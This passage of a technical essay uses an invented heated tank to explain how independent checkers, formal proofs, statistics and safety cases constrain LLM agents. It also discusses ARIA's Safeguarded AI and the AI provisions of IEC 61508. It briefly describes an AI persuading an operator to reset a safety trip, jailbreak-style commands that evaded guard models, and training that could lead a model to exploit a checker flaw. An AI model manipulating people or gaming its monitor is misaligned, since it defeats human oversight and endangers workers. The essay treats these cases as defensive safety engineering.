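Checks on single actions can all pass while the combined result breaks a rule. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a simple example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, so it passes its agent's own check, but if both agents spend at the same time, the total is $105,000. Database engineers call this error write skew.

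The same problem can arise physically in the tank. Suppose one agent controls the heater, another controls the inlet valve, and the temperature reading is 90 °C. Alone, a heater setting of 80 percent would raise the temperature to 90.8 °C by the next reading, and warm liquid from the inlet would raise it to 90.3 °C. Both results are below 91 °C, but the two commands together would raise it to 91.1 °C.

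Sterling's remedy is to let agents propose changes and have one central component decide on them. This component sees the whole state, handles one proposal at a time and accepts a change only if every system-wide rule would still hold afterwards. After it approves $45,000, only $55,000 remains, so it rejects the request for $60,000. In the tank example, a central checker would account for the expected effects of commands already approved before judging the next one. Sterling proves that this design preserves the stated rules whatever the agents propose, but notes that it will enforce a badly specified rule just as reliably.

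Actions can also add up over time. A limit of half the motor's travel per move does not stop an agent from making two moves of 40 percent each. If the danger depends on the distance covered within a minute, the rule has to limit the total for that minute, and the checker has to keep a record of earlier moves.

RSS's rules are chosen to avoid joint calculations. A car works out the proper response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because braking for one car never conflicts with braking for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a car to speed up when someone approaches from behind would destroy this property, because it could require acceleration and braking at once. Budgets and shared heat also lack this property, because each approved action uses up some of the margin that the other approvals relied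 on.

Dangerous combinations of software tool calls often involve information passing from one tool to another. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send e-mail, but not to e-mail the file's contents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses STPA to find such hazards and restricts which data may pass between tools. To enforce these restrictions, the gate needs a reliable record of where each piece of data came from, which is hard to keep once the data has passed through the model's context.

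### Are three layers of checks necessary?

The examples so far use different kinds of information at different times. Bensalem and colleagues, whose probability bound for three combined checks came up in connection with safety filters, argue that this makes three separate checks unavoidable. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods. The argument has four premises:

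1. Many physical actions are irreversible. A check must therefore confirm that the plan follows the user's instructions and the applicable policies before the robot starts, using only information available before it observes anything.
2. Whether the robot is in conditions it is fit to operate in depends on its actual surroundings, such as a room that is closed for a medical procedure. It can only establish this by observation.
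3. Whether its movements are safe depends on the path and the forces, which do not exist until it moves.
4. Earlier information does not settle later questions. The same plan can meet an open room or a closed one, and in the same room the arm can move safely or hit somebody.

They conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified checks either leaves one of the questions unanswered or puts all three checks in one component, where nobody can inspect them separately.

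The fourth premise is sound because identical inputs cannot support opposite answers, the same reasoning used in the proof about paired commands. The third is also hard to dispute for a robot among people. The first is too strong. Irreversibility is a reason to check a plan before acting, but the robot can read its sensors as part of that check, before it moves. It may need to, because whether a visit would disturb a resident may depend on whether the resident is asleep, which the robot cannot tell from the instructions alone.

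Bensalem and colleagues anticipate a design like this and reply that it would still work in two phases, and so reconstruct the layers. Under that reply, no counterexample is possible, because any single component that handles everything correctly counts as three layers. Their argument is then a claim about three kinds of question, plus a practical reason to keep the answers in separate components. Engineers can test a check and estimate its failure rate only if they can observe its result by itself. The practical reason is persuasive, and it is close to the usual argument for separating a safety function from ordinary control.

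How many layers a system needs depends on which losses count. On the tank, one small program can check all three rules in every cycle. It enforces both the minimum level, which is an operating condition, and the 91 °C threshold, which concerns the physical process, but it does not check intent. A model could therefore heat the wrong recipe to 70 °C and spoil a batch without scalding anyone. If the owners count a spoiled batch as a loss, they also need a check against the production schedule. Bensalem and colleagues include policy and ethics in safety, so they need the intent layer from the start. For groups of agents, they propose a further layer that checks where messages come from.

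They also cite a benchmark in which none of 16 agents reached a safety score of 60 percent, and the agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30 percent) than on safe content (68 percent). They acknowledge that such figures are consistent with their argument but do not prove it.

### Harm that no sensor measures

Suppose the language model never proposes a dangerous heater setting, but writes to the operator, "The thermometer reads high today, so you can safely reset the trip." If the operator believes the message and resets the trip, the protection is lost without any command reaching the checker.

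A rule like those for the tank needs a quantity and a limit, and a message has neither. Bensalem and colleagues note more generally that engineers can calculate how far a system is from violating a limit on temperature, time or distance, but there is no suitable measure yet for meaning. "Reset the trip after the liquid has cooled" and "Reset the trip before the liquid has cooled" differ by one word but give opposite instructions, while two sentences with no words in common can give the same advice.

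Taukoor and colleagues met this problem when they labelled their test commands. A program could work out the correct labels for temperatures and speeds from the rules. But for 87 commands worded to bypass a protection, one author had to judge the wording, and a second person checked the labels. Llama-Guard missed 34 of these commands. Granite Guardian missed only two, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless commands. Another ten commands included a claim that somebody had approved the action, and the text alone cannot show whether such a claim is true.

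Designers can make some of these cases tractable by basing the rule on something a program can look up instead of on the words. A checker can ignore claims of approval and consult a record that only supervisors can change. It can also refuse to reset the trip while its own thermometer reads above 60 °C, whatever the operator has been told. Both remedies work because the harm can only happen through equipment that the checker controls.

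Persuasion often bypasses the gate. For example, no gate checks the action if a model convinces a nurse to give the wrong dose by hand, or a customer to transfer money from an account held elsewhere. Agents can also mislead each other. Bensalem and colleagues describe attacks in which several messages, each true and within the rules, lead another agent to a false conclusion. They propose an extra layer that would trace every instruction back to a verified person, which would expose a forged instruction but not a misleading selection of facts.

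## Verifying the checker and its claimed failure rate

Before the tank's cut-off can count as SIL 2, its designers need separate evidence for each of three claims: the rules are right, the checker enforces them, and the complete cut-off fails on at most one demand in 500.

| Claim | How it could be false on the tank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules prevent the hazard | No rule covers hot liquid from the inlet | Hazard review, measurements on the real tank |
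| The checker enforces the rules | Somebody typed 99 °C instead of 91 °C | Formal proof, structural testing |
| The cut-off fails rarely enough | The switch contacts weld, or the thermometer drifts | Fault injection, repeated test demands, operating records |

Engineers use the term "validation" for work on the first claim. They could fill the tank to 40 percent, the lowest level at which the heater may run, switch on full power and measure how fast the liquid warms. If it warmed by 0.25 °C per second instead of the assumed 0.2, the two 5-second delays would add 2.5 °C instead of 2 °C, and the liquid could reach 95.5 °C with a threshold of 91 °C. A proof about the program could not reveal this, because the program would be following the rule exactly.

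### Formal proof on the tank

A test covers only the cases somebody tried. Formal methods prove mathematically that a design has a property in every case, provided the model of the design and its surroundings is accurate. Three of these methods suit different parts of the tank.

Model checking explores every state a model can reach. Suppose the designers describe the tank by its temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 100, the last reading the checker received, and three yes-or-no facts: whether the sensor works, whether the switch is open, and whether a trip is waiting for a reset. That gives about 82,000 combinations, few enough for a computer to visit them all. If the program reuses the last good reading when the sensor drops out, the model checker will find the error and print a sequence that leads to it, in which the reading is 90 °C, the sensor drops out, the heater stays at full power,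 and six steps later the liquid is at 96 °C. The tank's third rule gives the switch 5 seconds to open, so checking it requires a model checker for systems with time limits, such as UPPAAL. *A Systematic Literature Review on Model-driven Engineering for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) mentions a pacemaker verified with UPPAAL.

Reachability analysis works with continuous quantities, starting from a range of states and calculating a range that contains every state the equipment could reach next. For the tank, this means running the earlier threshold calculation forwards. From a reading just under 91 °C, the upper end of the range climbs to 95 °C and never passes the limit. If the designers let the heater run with the tank only 20 percent full, half the minimum level, the liquid could warm twice as fast as assumed. The upper end would then rise to at least 97 °C and the proof would fail. A proof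 can also fail when there is no real danger, because the calculated range may include states that the equipment can never reach. When a proof fails, engineers have to refine the calculation or change the design.

Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps, which a program can check. It can cover all values of a quantity at once. For the tank, the designers could prove that the liquid stays within the limit whenever

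trip point + sensor error + heating rate × (sampling interval + switching time) + residual heat ≤ 95

With the tank's figures, the left side is exactly 95. The proof is by induction. The liquid starts within the limit, and no cycle of the checker can take it outside. The proof covers all values, so it also applies to new equipment as long as the inequality still holds.

A practical reason to keep the checker small is that proofs about large programs take much more work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. It withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann adds that the effort of such proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

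A supplier who calls the tank's checker "formally verified" should also state which property was proved, and whether the proof covers an abstract design, a detailed model, or the program that actually runs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that formal verification may apply to any of these, and that the proved property can be as modest as "the program never crashes" or as demanding as a complete specification.

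The programming language also affects how much work verification takes. In the TIGARS project (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) found no mathematically based tools for analysing Python programs without running them. They advised companies without suitable tools to consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language that engineers can verify. On the tank, this advice would apply to the small program that converts the language model's text into a heater setting, if the safety argument depended on that program.

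Structural testing covers some of what a proof of the design leaves out, because the tests run on the finished device. Engineers choose the tests based on the program's structure. Suppose the checker switches the heater off if the reading is at least 91 °C, the level is below 40 percent or the sensor signal is missing. Four tests show that each condition can switch the heater off by itself.

| Reading | Level | Sensor signal | Correct result |
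|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 60% | Present | Setting passes |
| 92 °C | 60% | Present | Off |
| 80 °C | 30% | Present | Off |
| 80 °C | 60% | Missing | Off |

Aviation guidance requires this kind of coverage for DAL A software. The four tests would still miss a threshold mistyped as 91.5 °C, so testers also try values at and just below each limit.

### A run-time test of the model itself

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that all such proofs cover a mathematical model, and apply to the real equipment only as far as the model fits it. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a proved model into a test that runs alongside the equipment and checks whether the model fits it.

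The starting point is a theorem of the form

A → [α*] S

Here α is one cycle of the whole system, including the controller's decision and the physics that follows. The star means any number of repetitions, so the theorem means that if condition A holds at the start, condition S holds after any number of cycles. For the tank, A would be "the liquid is cool and the heater is off", α would be "read the thermometer, set the heater, let 5 seconds pass", and S would be "the liquid is at or below 95 °C".

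After each cycle, ModelPlex asks whether any run of α could have led from the old values to the new ones. As Mitsch and Platzer explain in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the method reduces this question to a formula about old and new values, and a proof guarantees that the resulting test preserves safety. With a perfect thermometer, the tank's formula would include

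new temperature ≤ old temperature + heater power in percent ÷ 100

Suppose the liquid is at 70 °C and the heater runs at 80 percent. The model allows at most 70.8 °C at the next sample. If the level sensor had stuck and the tank were only 20 percent full, the liquid would reach 71.6 °C, the test would fail, and the checker would cut the power about 20 °C below the threshold. An ordinary Simplex decision module checks only whether the command is safe, while ModelPlex also checks whether the equipment still behaves as the proof assumed.

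Measurement error makes this harder. The tank's thermometer can be off by 1 °C in either direction, so two readings can differ by up to 2 °C more than the temperatures do. A test that allows for this error would accept the jump to 71.6 °C. Comparing readings over a longer time helps. In five intervals at full power, the model allows the readings to rise by at most 7 °C, while a tank that is 20 percent full warms by 10 °C and its readings rise by at least 8 °C. The test would therefore detect the problem within 25 seconds, which is soon enough if heating starts at 70 °C but not if it starts at 85 °C. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to uncertain measurements. However, a test of this kind can detect a deviation only after it has begun, so the equipment needs enough margin to reach a safe state.

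### How many tests a failure rate needs

The hardware can fail even if the program is correct, so engineers use fault injection, creating faults on purpose and watching what the system does. They can bridge the contacts of the tank's power switch to imitate a weld, unplug the thermometer, freeze the processor or change a value in memory. If the checker's diagnostics detected 184 of 200 injected faults, its diagnostic coverage would be about 92 percent, in the medium band. The estimate depends on the choice of faults, since unplugging the thermometer 200 times would not show whether the diagnostics can detect one that drifts.

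For the overall failure probability, engineers can simulate demands and count failures. If the cut-off fails on a share p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the designers need enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

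| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 0.002 of demands (the tank's target) | About 1,500 demands | 10 days at 10 minutes per test |
| Fails on fewer than 0.0001 of demands | About 30,000 demands | 7 months at 10 minutes per test |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

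The testing in the first two rows is feasible. The last row uses aviation's rate for catastrophic failures, and showing that a checker meets it would take 34 years without a failure, even with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish rates this low for ordinary or fault-tolerant software. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and found that these models still require excessive testing.

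Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote in 1993 that someone who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for a year without failure can give it only about an even chance of getting through another year. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientifically justified reliability claims are relatively modest.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards have to suit every case, so they are unlikely to require this, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can credibly demonstrate failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁴. The tank's target is 20 times less demanding, so it is within that range.

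The figure is valid only under two conditions. First, the testers need a reliable way to tell a correct response from a wrong one. This is easy on the tank, since a separate thermometer shows whether the liquid passed 95 °C. Second, the test demands must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. This is harder because the language model creates many of the demands. If the model tends to overheat small batches, 1,500 tests with a full tank are poor evidence. When the supplier replaces the model, the mix of demands may change even if the cut-off stays the same.

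The same arithmetic applies to the assumed demand rate of one unsafe command every two years. To support it with 95 percent confidence, the designers would need six years of operation or about 38 million simulated proposals, with no unsafe command in either case. Few suppliers leave a language model unchanged for six years, so simulation is the realistic choice, but the simulated situations have to be representative too.

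### Pairing a tested channel with one that may be perfect

Testing alone becomes an impractical way to demonstrate failure probabilities somewhere below 10⁻⁴. Designers also cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two programs to find the chance that both fail, because programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which a multiplication is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired and so much simpler that it might contain no design faults.

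The complicated channel is A and the simple one is B. B is "perfect" if no design fault would ever make it fail, however long it operates. p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that B is not perfect. There are four cases, depending on whether A fails and whether B is perfect.

| | B is perfect | B is not perfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works on this demand | Safe | Safe |
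| A fails on this demand | Safe | Counted as a failure |

The last cell is deliberately pessimistic, because an imperfect B might still work on this demand. The rest follows in three steps:

1. P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is not perfect)
2. = P(A fails, given that B is not perfect) × P(B is not perfect)
3. = p_A × p_B

The third step is valid because perfection concerns B's whole life, not one demand, so learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't make A any more likely to fail on a given demand. The step would be invalid with two ordinary channels, because if B fails on a demand, that suggests the demand is difficult for A too.

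Suppose the tank has a programmed checker as channel A and a hardwired temperature limiter with its own thermometer and switch as channel B. If A has passed 1,500 test demands, the designers can use 0.002 for p_A. If they think there is a 5 percent chance that the limiter has a design fault, the bound is 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. They would need 30,000 test demands to show the same figure by testing the two channels together.

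The result has conditions:

- Either channel must be able to reach the safe state alone, with almost nothing shared between them.
- B must never have failed from a design fault. One such failure in testing ends the claim, and the designers have to replace B entirely.
- Both channels must work from a correct statement of the danger. A proof that B meets its specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
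- The formula covers only design faults, so failures of worn parts come on top.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's opinions about them can be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor will also trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a separate probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists. Writing P_A and P_B for the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes

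P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which is also the limit that guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends for claims about common-cause faults. For a system like Sizewell B's, with 10⁻³ for A and an illustrative 10⁻² for B, the bound would be 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| C | P_A | P_B | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.00011 |
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.00101 |
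| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0101 |

The pair would meet the target of 0.002 even if the limiter had a 50 percent chance of containing a flaw, and even after adding the 0.0005 calculated earlier for worn parts in two channels. But if the designers saw a 1 percent chance that both channels share a wrong threshold, the pair would miss the target by a factor of five. The designers could address this by measuring the heating rate, but not by testing the program more.

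P_B is the hardest number to defend because it expresses a degree of belief. Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting it as the proportion of flawed programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for this problem. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, by Strigini, David Wright and others, seeks support in experience with similar earlier systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", and note that methods which avoid modelling the link between an assessor's two beliefs give more pessimistic bounds.

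Littlewood and Rushby also extend their analysis to a complex channel with a simple monitor, which is closer to the language model and its checker. By the same reasoning, the rate at which the tank overheats is at most the rate at which the model sends unsafe commands, multiplied by the probability that the checker has a flaw. With one unsafe command every two years and a 5 percent chance of a flaw, this upper limit is once in 40 years, far more often than the tolerable once in 1,000 years. The designers would have to either be 99.8 percent confident that the checker has no flaws or rely on its measured failure rate.

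A learned proposer can also invalidate the third step of the derivation. Suppose the checker wrongly passes high settings just after a restart, and the supplier keeps training the model on the tank's records. Batches finish sooner when those settings pass, so training may make the model propose them more often. The checker's flaw would then increase the rate of unsafe commands, and the multiplication would understate the risk. Freezing the model during operation removes this particular link between the checker's flaw and the model's commands.

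### The safety case

A safety case joins this evidence into one argument that a reviewer can challenge. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems in a notation with three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact that supports it, and an argument is the reason the evidence is sufficient. Safety-case writers divide a broad claim such as "the tank is adequately safe" into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. Every division needs a side claim to justify it. If the tank's case divides "the liquid never overheats" into one claim per heat source, the side claim is that the list of heat sources is complete.

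Authors who follow the templates also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the liquid reached 96 °C. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim.

| Claim in the tank's case | Evidence | Undercutting defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of 91 °C leaves enough margin | Heating rate measured at the lowest level | Somebody has since fitted a stronger heater |
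| The checker enforces the three rules | Machine-checked proof and structural tests | The proof covers the source program, not the compiled one |
| The cut-off fails on at most one demand in 500 | 1,500 failure-free tests | The tests used water, but the product coats the thermometer |
| The model sends one unsafe command in two years | 38 million simulated proposals | The supplier has replaced the model |

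When someone raises a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the argument, the safety-case writers answer it with new evidence or a design change and add the answer to the case. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim, which can expose the bias of people assessing their own system. Researchers are still working out how to combine the remaining doubts into one level of confidence, and most cases rely on judgement for this.

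One recurring weakness in safety cases built on monitors is a step that both channels share before they divide. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from its angle-of-attack data. Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for decades, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that this algorithm had no diverse backup. Two checkers on the tank would have the same weakness if one program cleaned up the temperature readings for both.

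A claimed failure rate can also rest on an untested assumption that failures are independent. The TIGARS project asks for experimental data, where possible, on how failures are correlated. It also notes that diversity can make a system more complex and give attackers more ways in.

A case can also become outdated. TIGARS asks for an argument that the system is fit for its first use and will remain trustworthy as its surroundings, faults and attackers change. For the tank, the case should list the events that reopen it: a new language model, a new heater, a new recipe or an unexplained trip.

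### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach from equipment to AI outputs in general, in a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that a given output meets the specification under the world model. For the tank, these would be the heating equation, the 95 °C limit and a program that checks a proof attached to each proposed plan. The proposal applies the same scheme to a power grid or a clinical trial.

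The AI may find the proof itself, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The specification can set an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, instead of a fixed limit. For systems too complicated for a proof by hand, Ammann's plan includes neural networks as certificates, which a small trusted program would check.

Each of the framework's three parts draws objections, and the most serious concern the world model. A model of the tank needs one heating rate, but a general assistant affects people, and no equation predicts what an operator will do after reading its advice. Zheng and colleagues note that even for robots, the link between sensor data and symbols such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete in open surroundings, and that better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty. Run-time tests like those in ModelPlex, which Ammann's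 plan includes, can reveal that a model no longer fits, but they come too late to prevent harm that is immediate and irreversible.

Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. If an AI also drafts the specification, a reviewer may approve thousands of lines without noticing that a hazard is missing. Zheng and colleagues also report severe problems in applying formal verification directly to large AI models. They recommend proving properties of smaller parts and of the interfaces between them, and treating AI-written specifications as drafts that something else must check. Guaranteed Safe AI avoids part of the scale problem by verifying outputs instead of the network, but a large world model can make even one output hard to verify.

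The largest public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple set it up to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme has since changed course twice.

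In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, quoted in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), said general AI models had improved so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. The money went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then moved the applications towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

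Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with proposals due by 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

ARIA's reasons for changing course concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of adoption, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics failed. But software is an easier test than a chemical plant, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the processor, while engineers have to measure how a tank heats and keep checking that the measurements still hold. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but would leave the objection about world models largely unanswered. Ammann still lists industrial process control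 among possible later applications, with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together.

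## Whether a learned model can itself perform a safety function

On the tank, a thermometer detects the hazard, so the checker needs no learned parts. Other hazards are harder to detect. Suppose a warehouse robot must stop for people but drive right up to pallets to lift them (the robot and its figures are invented, like the tank). A laser scanner can detect an object 2 metres ahead, but it can't distinguish a person from a pallet. A neural network that processes camera images usually can, and no conventional program does it nearly as well. If the robot relies on the network to decide when to stop, the network is part of the safety function, and there is nothing simpler to check its output.

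Suppose the hazard analysis calls for PL d, which allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and someone steps in front of the robot once an hour. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the network may miss at most one person in a million. To support that claim, the designers would need about three million encounters without a miss, by the 3 ÷ p rule for failure-free tests.

Counting camera frames instead of encounters makes the task look easier than it is, because successive frames show the same person in the same light and so their misses are not independent. If they were independent, a network that misses a person in 5 percent of frames and has five frames in which to react would miss all five with probability 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. But if 2 percent of people are hard to recognise, perhaps because they are crouching in a dark aisle, and the network misses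 them in every frame, it fails in 2 percent of encounters.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts such cases by grading an AI component on two scales. One, the usage level, describes the component's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The network stops the robot |
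| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the program for the tank's cut-off |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool drafts the program for a diagnostic display |
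| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model changes how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model plans cleaning shifts on an isolated computer |

The technology class describes how far engineers can justify the component. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, they cannot identify such requirements and methods.

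A component's class depends on what engineers can check, not on whether a machine learned it. Suppose a program learns from the tank's records how fast full power heats the liquid. An engineer can compare that single number with a measurement, so the program could belong to class I. An engineer could not check a network's millions of learned weights this way. ISO/IEC place the software libraries that run a network in class I, but consider the network itself more likely to be class II or III.

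| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply, with extra requirements for that level | No adequate properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development. Learning during operation is possible only at level D.

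Whether the warehouse robot's network can perform the safety function depends on whether it belongs to class II or class III. To argue for class II, the designers go through three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage they name a desirable property, choose methods to examine it and set an acceptance criterion. For example, they might require that the network recognises people in dim light, and set a limit on the share of people it may miss in dark aisles. Egawa and Mariani list possible measures for pixels, single images, sequences and whole data sets. Measuring over sequences suits this robot, because a person is in no danger if the network misses them in one frame but recognises them in the next.

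The scheme is stricter about the tank's language model than the allocation rule, which lets the model stay outside the safety rules if an independent checker can always force a safe state. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the tank's model does. A language model is probably class III, for which the scheme has no methods at level C.

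The designers could argue for level D without relying on the demand rate. If the cut-off has at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the high-demand limit calculated earlier, the tank overheats no more than about once in a thousand years, however many unsafe commands the model sends. The designers would have to demonstrate this hourly rate instead of one failure in 500 demands, but they would no longer have to defend an estimate of the demand rate.

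### Ladkin's objection about adaptive controllers

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, doubts that the report describes every kind of AI it is meant to cover. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), he reads the report as dividing an AI system into a model, which stores knowledge like an oracle, and an ordinary algorithm, which queries the model to make, for instance, a prediction. The algorithm resembles a software library, so engineers can verify it by existing methods.

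Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could keep flying normally after some control surfaces had stopped working. A model of the aircraft and its surroundings passes a fixed set of data to this kind of controller, which does not query the model. The controller outputs a command to the control surfaces, not a prediction. The learned part is inside the controller, where TR 5469 describes only conventional software, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

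Part of this objection depends on wording that is no longer in the published report. Ladkin quotes a passage about an algorithm and a model, but the published ISO/IEC text describes a model and its parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A network that turns sensor readings into rudder commands fits that description well enough, and a prediction is only one example of an output. But NASA's type of controller can keep adapting in flight, and the scheme allows no learning during operation at levels A1 to C. Ladkin's practical conclusion therefore holds for controllers that keep learning, though for a different reason.

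Ladkin proposes other properties to assess. A domain is precise if questions about it have definite answers, and vague otherwise. "Is the liquid above 91 °C?" is a precise question, while "Is there a person in the robot's path?" is vaguer because somebody may be half hidden behind a shelf or about to step out from it. A model is accurate if its answers agree with reality, and traceable if it can output a chain of reasoning that justifies them. A model can be accurate in a vague domain, but its developers have to show this by comparing its answers with experience and expert judgement.

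### What the third edition of IEC 61508 would admit

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows little use of learned models. Its software part lists AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The drafts of the third edition allow more, but their general-requirements and software parts describe the permitted use differently.

| | Draft scope of Part 1 (general requirements) | Draft scope of Part 3 (software) |
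|---|---|---|
| Class I | Applies | Applies |
| Class II | Applies in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Named, without a clear statement that the standard applies |
| Class III | Not among the algorithms to which the standard applies | Named together with class II, equally unclear |
| Role of TS 22440 | Source of additional requirements for class II | Source of "further details" |

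The Part 1 draft that BSI published for comment is clear about its scope. The scope sentence in BSI's Part 3 draft says that the document applies to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon without saying whether it applies to them. A reader could take it to cover all three classes or suspect that some words are missing. The narrower reading is more plausible because Part 3 is meant to be used with Part 1, and the general requirements there would provide no basis for class III software rules. A supplier should not use the sentence to claim that the standard covers a class III model.

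The two drafts also cite different clauses of the vocabulary part for the definitions of the classes. Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, and Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Part 1's numbering seems to be one clause off, because clause 3.2.17 of the vocabulary draft (IEC, 2025) defines "direct verification", a term about software tools.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to approval. National committees voted on the Part 3 (software) draft that BSI consulted on between February and May 2025. BSI's final draft of that part was ready for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The final vote on the Part 1 text that BSI consulted on closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

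TS 22440 is still in development. ISO/IEC plan a first part with requirements, for use alongside functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance, and the third contains examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts developing the series. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part on 11 April 2026, so at least one more ballot should follow.

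The order of publication matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 adds little on AI itself. BSI's summary of the changes mentions a clarification of the scope and references to outside guidance. If the third edition is published before TS 22440 is complete, developers of class II software will have a standard that allows their technology only in combination with requirements that are still in draft.

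### The case for keeping learned models out

Some engineers would never give a learned model responsibility for safety. Michael Bearman takes this position in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a 2026 opinion article in EHS Today. He accepts that AI can make a warehouse more productive, but wants independent systems to protect the people in it.

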